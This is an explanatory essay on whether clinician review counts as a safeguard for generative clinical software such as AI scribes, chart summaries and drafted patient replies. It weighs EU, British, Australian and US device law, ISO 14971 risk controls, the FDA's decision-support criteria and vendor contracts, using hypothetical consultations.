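# Clinician review as a safeguard for generative clinical software

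## What clinician review is and where it enters the law

Generative clinical software uses a generative model, usually a large language model, to write text for clinical care, such as visit notes, replies to patients, summaries of medical records and recommendations. Clinician review is the step in which a health professional reads that text, corrects it if needed and approves it before anyone acts on it. Vendors and regulators often call this a "human in the loop". Review matters legally because sellers of medical devices must show that their products are acceptably safe. Sellers of generative clinical software often argue that a clinician checks every output, so the product is low risk or falls outside device law.

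### One consultation, three drafts

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman sees her family doctor about dizziness. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, and takes apixaban, a blood thinner. An AI scribe runs on the doctor's computer while they talk. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a scribe usually records the appointment, converts the speech to text and arranges the text into the entries the medical record requires. That evening the woman writes through the patient portal that her stools have turned black, and another tool drafts the doctor's reply. A week later a cardiologist who has never met her opens the chart, and a summarising tool condenses twelve years of entries into one page.

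The doctor reviews the note by reading it, comparing it with her memory of the visit (or with the transcript, if the software keeps one), editing it and signing it. Once signed, the draft becomes the record, and other clinicians will rely on it. For the portal reply, she has to compare the draft with the patient's message and the medication list before sending it. The cardiologist has a harder task because he has no memory of the patient and can check the summary only against the chart, which the tool was supposed to save him from reading. He may not sign anything, and his review may consist only of deciding whether to trust the summary.

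Four kinds of error matter most, and each takes something different to notice.

| Error | In the invented case | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The note records a neurological examination that the doctor never performed | Memory of the visit |
| Omission | The chart summary leaves out a stomach bleed from seven years ago | The full chart, since the summary has no trace of the gap |
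| Wrong drug or wrong negation | The note lists amiodarone instead of amlodipine, or "no falls" after the patient described one | Close reading of single words, plus memory or a transcript |
| Wrong urgency | The reply offers a routine appointment for black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner | Clinical judgement and the medication list |

These errors do occur in real products, though the figures are rough. HealthDay (2026) reported a comparison of 11 scribes for possible use in the US Veterans Health Administration. The software did worse than human note-writers across five simulated scenarios, and the researchers worried most about omissions. Tandem Health's *MDR Class IIa certification*, a page for clinicians, cites a pilot study in which 94.7 per cent of generated notes had no significant error. About one note in nineteen therefore did, and a few of those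 errors could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected them. This figure comes from a single pilot and is cited by a company that sells scribes, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude.

Some losses do not fit the table well. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health system Kaiser Permanente, told reporters that his scribe misses emotional tone, and that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. A transcript would not help a reviewer notice this loss, because it also leaves out how the patient spoke.

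### Medical device, intended purpose, risk class

Whether the law covers any of these tools depends first on how it defines a medical device. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the product's clinical data. US law uses the term "intended use" and has an exclusion for some decision support software. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, or TGA, likewise regulates a digital scribe as a device only if it has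 a therapeutic purpose.

Because a product's stated purpose carries so much weight, two products that do the same thing can be classified differently. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on scribes and related tools from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works through nine example products. Two of them summarise a consultation for the clinician to review, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes. A manufacturer cannot undo such a claim with a general disclaimer elsewhere in its material. Doctors' bodies have the opposite concern, that a modest description may be enough to keep a product out of device regulation. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently according to their marketing, regardless of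 what they do in practice, and that responsibility would then fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts.

A product that counts as a device also needs a risk class. The EU has four (I, IIa, IIb and III), based on what a Council of the EU document calls the devices' "intended purpose and inherent risks". Britain uses the same four labels under older rules. The step from I to IIa matters most for this software because a Class I manufacturer can generally declare for itself that its product meets the requirements, while from IIa upwards an independent organisation has to certify the product. This is a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Britain.

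According to Legal 500, a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment in the EU also becomes a high-risk system under the AI Act. High-risk status brings a duty of human oversight, which falls on both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the product, according to *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Vendors cite a human check as a reason to keep their products out of the stricter category, but the AI Act also requires one for products in that category.

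### Risk, and the order of risk controls

The MDR and *Medical devices* (2019), the international risk management standard known as ISO 14971, both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Clinician review affects almost only the probability. If the doctor spots "amiodarone" in the note, the wrong drug does not reach the patient, but if she misses it, the harm is as severe as it would have been without review. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the level.

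A risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or the severity of harm. Manufacturers may not pick freely among them. In Annex I to the MDR the European Union sets this order of priority:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, take protection measures, including alarms, against risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Provide information for safety, such as warnings and precautions, and where appropriate train the users.

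ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in the same order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an explainer from the British standards body, illustrates the ranking with examples. A manufacturer can design a single-use device so that nobody can reuse it, which is safe design. Or it can print a warning against reuse, which is information and works only if someone reads and obeys it.

For a scribe, safe design might mean leaving out any function that proposes diagnoses or drugs. A protection measure might be software that marks every sentence with no counterpart in the transcript, or that blocks signing until the doctor has confirmed each drug by name. Information might be an on-screen reminder to check the note before signing. Real products may combine these measures.

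If the manufacturer merely instructs the doctor to check the software's output, that check seems to be the lowest-ranked kind of risk control. BSI classes "actions that the user needs to take or to avoid" to prevent a hazardous situation as information for safety, and the MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction. On this reading, a manufacturer may rely on review only after it has done what it can through design and protection measures.

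The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical software, gives the check more credit in its discussion of IEC 62304, the standard for developing such software. The standard sorts software into safety classes A to C by the harm an error could do. The safety class, which is separate from the legal risk class, determines how much documentation the manufacturer must produce. A control outside the software can lower the safety class, and the institute's examples include a mechanical stop, a second independent software system, and a user who checks values before anyone acts on them. The institute adds that the manufacturer must verify that the measure is effective, which for human checks usually means usability tests. It also warns against reading the order of priority as a ban on relying on information, which still counts as a risk control.

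Part of this dispute comes from using one phrase for different arrangements. A sentence in the manual and a locked signature button both put a clinician "in the loop", but the lock is part of the product and works however busy the clinician is. The journal article *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* similarly would have manufacturers define the human's control function, for instance with checklists, verify it before sale, and afterwards measure how often users override the output. Even a lock can become a formality, because a doctor can confirm five drug names in three seconds without reading them.

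No authoritative text settles where clinician review ranks as a safeguard. BSI issues its explainer for information only, and neither BSI nor the Johner Institute wrote those passages with generated prose in mind. Checking a page of fluent text takes more work than checking a number on a display. ISO published guidance on applying 14971 to machine learning in June 2026, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, released a draft titled *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft describes human oversight as essential throughout a device's life, but its list of risks includes "verification fatigue"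 and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

That list matters because ISO 14971 obliges manufacturers to examine whether a risk control introduces new risks. *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, an article by the consultancy Hardian Health, notes that development teams sometimes assume a human in the loop automatically reduces risk, and so skip this question for the control they rely on most. The EU's Annex I also requires manufacturers to reduce risks from use error by attending to the device's ergonomics, the environment of use, and the training and experience of its users. A missed mistake in a draft plausibly counts as use error, and if it does, the manufacturer cannot simply blame the doctor's carelessness.

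### Three claims that rest on review

Vendors and their advisers use clinician review to support three separate claims, and the evidence needed differs for each.

Legal 500 reports an understanding that scribes in the EU are not medical devices if they merely produce a first draft for a doctor to review and confirm. It adds that opinion now seems to be moving towards treating scribes as devices, some of them in the classes that need outside assessment. Earlier, in Medtech Insight's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, an expert, Gilbert, thought it unlikely that an EU regulator would class summarising tools as devices, because they neither diagnose nor decide treatment.

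Britain has gone furthest in accepting the claim. The MHRA says device law does not cover tools that transcribe, summarise, fill in structured lists, suggest codes for conditions named aloud, or draft letters and discharge summaries. Its stated reason is that their purpose is administrative, though a clinician reviews the output in every example it gives of them. A tool that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reviews them. The MHRA's only example without review is also a device, but that product orders tests by itself, so the example does not show whether a plain scribe without review would be a device. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, earlier MHRA guidance was stricter and treated software that summarised consultations into a patient's record as a device. The industry body techUK welcomed the new guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). BMJ Group's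 *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who objected that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

**The product is a device, but of a low class.** The vendor accepts regulation but argues that the software only assists, because the clinician makes the decision. The NHS's *Latest news* page on digital regulation records that in October 2025 NHS England made Class I status a condition for joining its registry of scribe suppliers. Nine months later the MHRA put plain summarising scribes outside device law. For tools still covered, the class under British rules depends on whether the software allows "direct diagnosis", which includes giving decisive information for a diagnosis. The MHRA treats software that estimates the probability of a disease as allowing direct diagnosis if clinicians are to rely on the estimate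 in choosing treatment, so a clinician's presence does not by itself keep a product in Class I. The EU's classification rule is worded differently and can lead to a higher class.

**The residual risk is acceptable.** Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied all its risk controls. A manufacturer making this claim may concede that its product is a device, even one of a higher class, and list clinician review as a control in the risk file. According to BSI, the manufacturer then verifies that the control is in place and works, and estimates the risk again. If the risk is still too high and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh the product's benefits against it. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must redesign the product, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

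Of the three claims, only the one about residual risk requires anyone to measure how many errors clinicians catch. A vendor can argue that a scribe is administrative, or that a doctor makes the final decision, without knowing how often doctors notice a wrong drug. If a product falls outside device law, that law doesn't require its maker to find out, although ISO notes that manufacturers of other products can choose to follow the same risk process.

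### Four positions

Defenders of clinician review argue that having a trained professional read, correct and approve each draft is a real safeguard, and that regulators should count it as one. A narrower view, set out most clearly in US law, counts review only when the clinician can see the basis for an output and check it independently. Supporters of the European approach would classify software by what people use its output for, so that text informing diagnosis or treatment gets closer scrutiny whoever reads it first. The most sceptical critics argue that people are poor at catching occasional errors in fluent text, especially when they are busy, and that manufacturers therefore cannot rely on clinicians to be the safeguard.

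## The case for counting clinician review as a safeguard

Long before generative software existed, doctors signed text they had not written. Human scribes sit in on consultations and write the note, dictation services turn recordings into letters, and senior doctors countersign entries by trainees. Whoever signs takes responsibility for the text. Developers of generative clinical software present their products as similar help. Heidi (2026), an Australian company that sells an AI scribe, advertises it as being like "your very own junior resident". A doctor at Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, likened its chart summaries to "a summary from a trusted colleague", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*.

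### A reader who was there and who answers for the text

Developers claim that clinicians read every draft before it is used. Microsoft says of Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes, referral letters and summaries for patients, that in all cases "a licensed medical staff member reviews and signs the output". Seth Hain, then a senior vice president at Epic, described his company's design to US senators in *AI Insight Forum Written Statement for Seth Hain* (2023). When a clinician opens a patient's message, a drafted reply appears beside it, and the clinician must choose to edit the draft or start from a blank page. Washington University in St Louis and its partner health system BJC use these drafts, and a director there told WashU that "there is no automation without clinician approval". Epic's design guarantees that someone makes a choice about each draft, but that person can choose without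 reading the whole draft.

The clinician who reviews a scribe's note is also the person best placed to know what happened in the visit. According to *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from the US scribe company Abridge, the clinician who conducted the visit reviews every note before it enters the record, partly because the correct note may depend on judgements that nobody spoke aloud. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) sent questions to 31 scribe developers, including Heidi. In its *American Psychiatric Association (APA) Question Responses* (2025), Heidi conceded that its product cannot capture tone of voice or facial expression unless the clinician adds them. The doctor can fill such gaps from memory, which is probably the best reason to count her review as more than proofreading.

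The reviewing clinician is also licensed and accountable. Microsoft restricts Dragon Copilot to qualified members of the care team who are trained to use it. Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, expects them to check the transcript as well as the note, as one of its *Case studies* illustrates. This is demanding, since Heidi reported to the APA a median word error rate of 11 per cent for its transcription. A doctor who checks a note only against the transcript is therefore checking it against an imperfect record.

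The vendors' contracts also place responsibility on clinicians, in stronger terms. Heidi's usage policy places final responsibility for medical decisions and for the accuracy of notes "solely with the medical practitioner", even where Heidi supplies tools to help with checking. Heidi's terms of use (2026) require users to review outputs manually before relying on them and to indemnify the company against losses arising from their use of the product, unless Heidi's own unlawful or wilful misconduct caused those losses. The terms also cap Heidi's liability in any year at that year's fees. Abridge gives clinicians no warranty of accuracy and caps its liability at the greater of $1,000 and the previous twelve months' payments.

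Accountability supports safety because a doctor who could lose her licence over a false entry has a strong reason to read carefully. But it does not give her more time or make a plausible error easier to see. If liability makes people careful, contracts that move it from the vendor to the doctor also weaken the vendor's reason to be careful.

### Review as the last of several checks

Abridge's software screens its drafts for errors before the clinician reviews them. After the software writes a draft, a separate model, trained on more than 50,000 examples, checks whether the conversation supports each claim. A third component corrects or deletes any claim flagged as unsupported, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it before the doctor sees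 the note. She can then use a feature called Linked Evidence to see the basis for each part of the summary.

On Abridge's own benchmark, the detector caught 97 per cent of unsupported claims, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. The benchmark contains over 10,000 realistic encounters, and Abridge altered some claims so that the conversation no longer supported them. The company concludes that its automated checks and clinician review together ensure accuracy, but also writes that "no guardrail is perfect".

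This is a better argument than pointing to the clinician's signature alone, because fewer errors reach the clinician in the first place. The 97 per cent figure has limits, though. A detector that checks the claims in a draft can't catch omissions. The errors that remain have also already got past a purpose-built detector, so there is little reason to expect them to be easy to spot.

Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* lists omitted findings and hallucinated details among the product's limitations, and names automation bias as a concern. It advises customers on how they "design human oversight", recommending but not requiring that the interface mark AI-generated passages distinctly and offer one-click access to the transcript.

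### The human baseline

Defenders of review argue that it should not be compared with a perfect record, because the realistic alternative to a reviewed draft is a note that a tired doctor types at the end of the day. Describing the load on clinicians, Hain reported that patient messages had risen to 157 per cent of their pre-pandemic average and that 87 per cent of nurses in a 2022 survey said they had felt burnt out in the past year. HIT Consultant's report on Abridge's white paper noted that documentation errors "have long predated AI".

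Abridge's evidence for this baseline is a 2024 review of 48 studies that searched medical records for errors. Forty-seven of the studies found some. That is good evidence that errors are common, but the count doesn't show what share of notes contained errors or how serious those errors were. A study that found a single wrong date would count the same as one that found wrong doses throughout.

The baseline matters because it fixes how good review has to be. Suppose that a share *h* of notes contains a serious error when clinicians write alone, that a share *g* of generated drafts does, and that reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors (the detection rate). If each flawed draft has one serious error and the reviewer adds none, the share of flawed notes after review is *g*(1 − *d*). Reviewed drafts are then safer than unaided notes when

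*d* > 1 − *h*/*g*.

In an invented example where 5 per cent of drafts and 4 per cent of unaided notes have a serious error, reviewers need to catch just over a fifth of the draft errors for reviewed drafts to have fewer errors than unaided notes. If only 1 per cent of unaided notes have a serious error, reviewers must catch more than four fifths. So the defenders are right that a poor human record lowers the share of errors reviewers must catch. To show what that share is, they would need both error rates, *h* and *g*, from the same kind of consultation, counted in the same way.

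Vendors' figures for *g* are no more reliable. Heidi told the APA that hallucinations occur in under 1 per cent of sessions, based on user feedback and checks by its own clinicians. The APA did not verify this, and Heidi said that no study had tested its product specifically. User feedback also includes only the errors that reviewers noticed, so inattentive reviewers would make the product look more accurate. Even 1 per cent is a lot at Heidi's scale. Its head of legal, Yass Omar, said in BetaKit's *Why regulatory rigour is becoming a competitive edge in clinical AI* that being one per cent off would affect "hundreds of thousands of consultations".

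The Veterans Health Administration comparison that HealthDay reported, in which human note-writers did better than the software, seems to cover unedited drafts, whereas the vendors' claim is about notes that a clinician has corrected. The comparison suggests that *g* is higher than *h*, and so that clinicians reviewing the drafts have substantial problems to correct.

The baseline argument also creates a difficulty for defenders of clinician review. Clinicians presumably wrote or signed most of the faulty records in those 47 studies. This is only loose evidence of how well they would review, because catching a mistake in someone else's text is a different task from avoiding one's own. Still, a defender who stresses how error-prone overworked clinicians are cannot then assume that the same clinicians will review attentively.

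Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends doctors in legal claims, supports human oversight at present because AI systems are fragile and opaque and cannot fully grasp a patient's values or circumstances. But it expects the performance gap to widen, and warns that the clinician "may increasingly become the weak link" by introducing errors into an otherwise reliable system, as in the case in the formula above where the reviewer adds errors.

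### Delay, clarity and training

The final argument is that premarket review would delay the benefits of scribes, which reduce clerical work. In one study of five hospitals, heavy users saved more than half an hour a day. Hain called drafting tools "high-reward, low-risk workflows" and told the senators that unclear and overlapping rules were already slowing adoption. He asked for lighter treatment of low-risk uses. He added that if regulators restricted clinicians' tools while public chatbots stayed open to everyone, patients might end up with better generative AI than their doctors.

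HealthDay reported that Abridge's general counsel "broadly supports" proposed US rules that would loosen requirements for health record software. Critics object that the proposals drop a requirement to test products on real users. Altera Digital Health, which develops record systems, thinks companies would still have to test but would no longer have to report the results. If Altera is right, outsiders would no longer see the results of tests that could show whether clinicians can review text effectively on a given screen.

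Australian companies were less hostile to regulation than this might suggest. *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, in Rheumatology Republic, gathered their responses after the TGA reported that many scribes suggest diagnoses and may be on sale unlawfully. Jessica White of Best Practice, which makes practice management software and works with scribe companies, welcomed premarket approval but feared that a strict framework would stifle innovation. Some of her partners are doctors with start-ups who "don't have $100,000" to spend on compliance. She argued that a scribe which recommends a treatment path is "not actually deciding an outcome", because it only presents options. Emma Hossack, head of the Medical Software Industry Association, mainly wanted clarity. She accepted regulation for scribes that could influence clinical decisions, and said that entry on the Australian register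 is "not especially onerous". Her remark somewhat weakens the argument from delay, at least for products in the lower classes.

The TGA found that some developers wanted healthcare providers to verify outputs while limiting access to information about the data used to train or test the product, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. Enrico Coiera, who directs a health informatics centre at Macquarie University, told Rheumatology Republic that vendors should publish error rates and kinds of error, because that "helps the clinician know what to look for". Abridge's terms, by contrast, forbid users to publish benchmark or test results without the company's written consent. A vendor that relies on clinician review has good reason to tell reviewers where its product tends to fail, so the case for review requires more disclosure than some vendors have offered.

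Tim Cooper, a general practitioner and Heidi's clinical safety officer, makes a candid case for clinician review in *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored Healthcare Today article in which he declares his interest. He writes that around 40 per cent of British general practitioners now use an ambient scribe, and that the safety control is a clinician reading carefully. "Almost nobody has been trained to do it", he adds. The article's introduction says the missing safeguard is training, not regulation, but Cooper himself supports the move towards staged authorisation and continuous monitoring that a British government commission has recommended. He thinks it will enlarge the clinician's job.

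His proposal is reasonable, but it is a large concession. If he is right, the clinician review that vendors cite in their contracts and safety pages currently depends on people whom nobody has prepared to do it. Training also ranks last in the EU's order of risk controls, so a manufacturer could not offer it in place of safer design.

### How far the comparison with scribes and trainees holds

Dictation is the weakest precedent of the three. The doctor composes the sentences, and the service only transcribes them. Its mistakes are often misheard words that make no sense in context, so even a reader who skims can notice them. Errors in generated text tend to look plausible. Abridge's own example of a serious error is a note saying the patient "denies chest pain" when the patient had reported it.

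A human scribe is closer to generative software, because she also selects and condenses. But a doctor who works with her for months learns that she is good on medication and careless about family history, and reads her notes with that in mind. A supervisor does the same with trainees, checking a new one closely and a proven one less. The supervisor can also ask a trainee how he knows something, and a trainee who is unsure can say so before anyone asks. This kind of supervision works by focusing attention where a particular person is likely to fail.

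Users of a scribe product can also learn its habits, and software doesn't get tired. But each new version may change the pattern of errors that reviewers have learned to expect, even with sensible testing. Abridge tests new versions against old ones and monitors clinicians' edits after release, and Microsoft deploys new models after similar comparisons. The software does offer a transcript that the doctor can open beside the note, which a human scribe seldom can.

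The analogy holds fairly well for a plain scribe, provided that the doctor who was in the room reviews the note soon afterwards. It weakens as the products take on more tasks. Abridge now markets real-time decision support and order capture alongside its notes. Heidi's terms limit the product to "supporting your administrative processes", but its usage policy of the same date also describes AI that assists with clinical decision-making. Both sets of terms tell the doctor to check the output, but checking a recommendation takes knowledge of medicine and of the patient's history, which the doctor can't get from remembering the conversation.

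Drafted replies and chart summaries lack the feature that made the scribe's case strong. In *Never terse, always on*, an American Medical Association article, a doctor says that a physician or another member of the care team always checks the drafted message. That person may never have met the patient. Epic's summaries cite entries in the chart, and the clinician can hover over a citation to read the original. The cardiologist in the invented case could confirm every line this way and still not learn about the stomach bleed.

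## The case for crediting review only when the basis can be checked

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 credits clinician review by excluding some software that gives clinicians recommendations from the legal definition of a medical device, but only if its maker intends the clinician to be able to check the basis for a recommendation and decide for herself. A doctor who sees only the name of a suggested drug must either trust the suggestion or ignore it, but if she can also see why the program suggests it, she has a fair chance of catching a mistake.

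The exclusions are in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it interprets them in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. Companies may meet the law in other ways, but the guidance shows which products the agency means to pursue.

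Congress excluded certain functions from FDA regulation, not whole products. If a product has several functions, the FDA cannot regulate the excluded ones, though it may consider how they affect the rest. A software scribe that also suggests drugs has at least two functions, and their legal status can differ.

### The exclusion for patient records

Section 520(o)(1)(C) covers software that serves as an electronic patient record, so far as the records are meant to "transfer, store, convert formats, or display the equivalent of a paper medical chart". It has three conditions:

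1. Health professionals, or people working under their supervision, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.
2. The records are part of health information technology certified under a federal programme.
3. The maker does not intend the function to interpret or analyse patient records for the purpose of diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

An AI scribe easily meets the first condition. Review is only one of four ways to meet it, so a note that a doctor stores without reading would also qualify. Congress seems to have written the condition to identify whose records it meant, and it set no standard for how carefully anyone reads them.

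Whether a scribe meets the second condition depends on how the vendor supplies it. A scribe built into a certified record system has a good claim to meet it, while a separate app that sends finished notes to such a system has a weaker one.

The third condition rules out a scribe that adds its own suspected diagnosis or treatment plan. It is less clear whether the condition also rules out a scribe that only condenses the visit. Choosing which of a patient's complaints belong in the note involves some interpretation, but a maker can argue that the purpose is documentation.

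Judging by its opening words, the exclusion fits a transcription tool better than a generative scribe. Turning speech into text might pass as converting formats, but a scribe then writes a new note that leaves out some of what was said.

A scribe's maker has two other arguments, neither of which depends on whether the doctor reads the note. The first is that section 520(o)(1)(A) excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The section's examples include billing, appointments and laboratory workflow but not clinical notes, although the word "including" leaves the list open. The second is that note-taking was never a device function, because the definition of a device concerns the diagnosis, treatment and prevention of disease. The second argument is probably better.

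A chart summary is harder to exclude from device law by these routes because the cardiologist in the hypothetical case wants it for treatment decisions. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that can count as clinical decision support, but the exclusion for clinical decision support has stricter terms.

### Four criteria for decision support

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a decision support function is outside device law if it meets all four of these criteria:

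1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
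4. Its maker intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. In the FDA's reading, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A radiologist's written report is information, while the scan is an image. The agency also classifies software as a device if it analyses recited sentences to diagnose bronchitis. The psychotherapist Paul Boyer found that his scribe did not capture the way a manic patient speaks. A scribe that did would probably fail the first criterion, however carefully he reviewed its notes.

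The third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals, and software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. It is unclear how this applies to a drafted portal reply, because the doctor reads it first but the advice is for the patient, and none of the FDA's examples covers this case. A maker could argue that the recommendation goes to the doctor, who then gives her own advice. On that argument, the review step determines who the user is and therefore the product's legal status.

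Under the third criterion, the FDA also holds that software must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. It applies this to software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" rather than a list of options.

### What the clinician must be able to see

For the fourth criterion the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

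- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be;
- a plain description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- facts about the particular patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Two of the FDA's examples show how a doctor's ability to check the basis for a recommendation affects whether software is regulated as a device. In one, software ranks approved cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a note on the strength of each, and the studies that best match her patient, and the FDA regards it as outside device law. In the other, software ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the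 full reports or the closest matches. The FDA regards that product as a device, even if its ranking is just as good.

The agency's third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states its purpose, users and overall performance. The FDA still finds that it fails, because the doctor cannot tell which facts from the record the software considered, how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups, or which variables drove the recommendation.

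Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA writes that the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The maker can satisfy this by how it describes the product's use, but that description doesn't establish that a doctor with forty messages waiting has the time.

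### The guidance of 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), on 28 September of that year. It published a revision on 6 January 2026 and made only a minor correction to it on 29 January. The comparison below uses the transcript of the older text in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a page from a firm that works with device makers.

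| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Fail the third criterion | The FDA extends the same leniency to some long-range scores, such as future cardiovascular risk, but not to a prediction for the next 24 hours |
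| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Belongs under the fourth criterion |
| Disclosure | Summary of the logic or methods, with data and validation | Summary of the "general approach", in detail suited to the user, with data and validation, and without overloading her |
| Automation bias | Explained under the third criterion, with a warning that people more readily accept a single output | Explained under the fourth criterion, without that warning |

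The first row matters most for generative software because a language model asked for a treatment will often name one. Under the 2022 guidance, software that named a single treatment was a device, and the FDA expected its maker to comply with device requirements. It is still a device under the 2026 guidance, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce those requirements if the conditions hold. The agency could withdraw this enforcement discretion without a new law.

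In 2022 the FDA treated single answers strictly, arguing that a user who sees one selected answer is more likely to accept it without looking at other information. The 2026 guidance keeps the definition of automation bias and the point that urgency makes it worse, but drops the argument about single answers. The new guidance contains no evidence that the argument was wrong, and its one reference on automation bias is a conference paper from 2004. The change therefore looks like a decision about how much risk to tolerate.

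Lawyers disagreed about how large the change was. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) saw a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health, based also on a revised guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that the agency had skipped public comment, which they thought unusual for more than minor changes. They also quoted Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence. Little changed for decision support that lists options, but Sheppard Mullin's description is closer for a tool that gives one answer.

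### Drafts for the clinician to finalise

Several of the FDA's new examples describe software that drafts something for a clinician. One writes a treatment plan, which may include drugs, for a patient diagnosed with cognitive impairment. Another turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. A third gives a differential diagnosis, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. All three fall under enforcement discretion, and in each case the agency adds that a health professional should review, revise and finalise the output, or that the maker intends one to.

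This is the closest the FDA comes to the vendors' argument. In 2022 it had held that software producing a treatment plan for a specific patient failed the third criterion. But the agency pairs most of its examples with a nearly identical product that remains under its oversight. If the treatment planner also analyses PET scans, it is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The same goes for the radiology tool if it reads the image itself or draws on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. A program that plans radiotherapy from scans "for review by an HCP" (a health care professional) is also a device. Clinicians would review the output of all these products, so review alone is not enough for the FDA to be lenient.

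The instruction to review and revise also does not replace the fourth criterion. Discretion applies only if the software otherwise meets the criteria, so a drafted treatment plan must still include a basis the doctor can check. A plain note drafted for signature raises a different question because it may contain no recommendation.

### One antibiotic, with citations

Suppose a hospital doctor is treating a man with pneumonia. A language model reads his chart and proposes amoxicillin, citing a treatment guideline and two chart entries. It has missed a scanned letter from 2015 that records a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, the family of drugs that includes amoxicillin.

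Under the first criterion, the model may use the written report of the chest X-ray but not the X-ray itself. Hospital records also contain repeated measurements, and the FDA considers software to be analysing a pattern if it looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the record. Less obviously, then, a model that reads the whole chart could also fail this criterion, so its maker would have to restrict its inputs.

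The second criterion allows symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines as inputs. It also allows general medical information, which the FDA expects to have been independently verified as accurate, reliable and free of important omissions. The cited guideline meets this standard. The large body of text used to train language models would not if it counts as an input, but the agency doesn't address whether it does.

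The proposal fails the third criterion because it names one drug. The FDA gives a very similar example, in which software recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate, but for many patients with pneumonia several antibiotics would be suitable. A model that names one of three suitable drugs seems to fall outside this enforcement discretion, and its maker would do better to have it list all three.

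The condition is also circular, because deciding that only one drug is suitable for this man is itself a clinical judgement. If the software makes that judgement, the doctor sees its conclusion but not the options it discarded. Here the software was wrong, since amoxicillin was unsuitable.

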